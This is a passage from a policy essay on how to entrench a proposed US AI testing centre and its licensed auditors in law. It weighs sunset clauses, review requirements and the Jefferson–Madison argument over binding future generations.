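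A government can also achieve a mild form of outcome immutability by getting companies to organise themselves around a policy, which makes it harder to reverse. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, but Texas's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, gives a legal defence to companies that substantially follow it. Companies that have trained staff and written contracts around the framework would lose by abandoning it, even if a president told NIST to withdraw it.

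The wider bill that Obernolte and Trahan drafted in June would go further. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the centre would license private auditors, and the largest developers would have to hire one to check that they follow their own safety plans and that the plans are good enough. The auditors' business would then depend on the law, as cannabis shops came to depend on the Justice Department's memos. The auditors would defend the audits in Washington even if the public forgot why Congress had required them, and they might do so even if the audits had become useless.

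### Review dates

A law with a sunset clause expires on a set date unless lawmakers vote to renew it. If Trump signed the testing centre's bill in December 2026, it would expire in December 2031. The president who takes office in January 2029 would inherit a centre with nearly three years of legal protection left, whereas Biden's reporting duty had no such protection when his successor took office.

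A sunset clause helps legitimacy by requiring a fresh vote, which is particularly valuable for a technology that may look very different in five years. But it also puts the law's durability at risk. The old policies that Freitas-Groff studied survived largely through neglect, whereas a law with a sunset clause expires unless legislators renew it.

A law can have organised business support and still depend on short-term renewals. A 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks was due to expire on 30 September 2025. It lapsed for about six weeks during a government shutdown, and Congress has since extended it only for short periods, most recently to 11 December 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations are asking for a renewal through 2035.

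The government's power to collect foreigners' communications under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lapsed on 12 June 2026 after Congress deadlocked. Lau, Frame and Lennett note that surveillance is likely to continue until March 2027 under existing certifications. Voluntary agreements between a testing centre and AI companies might similarly continue for a while, but the centre's staff could earn more elsewhere and might leave.

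Lawmakers can require reviews of a law without giving it an expiry date. The EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to evaluate the law every few years and propose changes. The act stays in force during these reviews. This protects the policy better than an expiry date would, but no elected body has to vote on the Commission's report.

### Is it fair to make a policy hard to undo?

In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living, so no generation should bind the next, and every law should expire after nineteen years. Madison replied that constantly expiring laws would cause disorder and leave people unsure of their property. He thought that if people could repeal a law and did not, they could be taken to accept it.

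Jefferson had already argued that the power to repeal a law is no substitute for an expiry date, because factions capture legislatures, bribery corrupts them, and every proposal meets obstacles. Safety advocates who want laws to be hard to reverse are counting on those same obstacles. If a law survives because its opponents cannot get sixty votes in the Senate, its survival is weak evidence of what people want, and Madison's inference of consent fails.

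The objection is a weak argument against writing the testing centre into law. Today the president alone can end the centre's work. If the bill passed, ending it would take a majority in Congress or a deliberate refusal to fund it. Moving that decision from the president to 535 elected legislators gives voters more say over it, because an ordinary statute constrains the president more than it constrains the public.

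The complaint about entrenchment is stronger against licensed auditors, who would profit from a rule and could spend some of the profit on keeping it. That would be entrenchment in Levinson and Sachs's sense. Requiring a vote on the audits every five or ten years would answer part of the complaint, but as with any sunset, the policy might lapse. A hospital that relies on early warnings from model testing would also oppose repeal, but it would do so because the policy protects its patients, and a democracy should want lawmakers to hear from the people a repeal would hurt.

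Making a policy durable also preserves its weaknesses. Under the June draft, information that companies gave the centre in confidence could not be used to regulate them on the same matter, and testing would remain voluntary, so companies could withdraw from it. A president elected in 2028 on a promise of compulsory testing could not order the centre to enforce it without first persuading Congress to rewrite a law that safety advocates had worked for years to pass.
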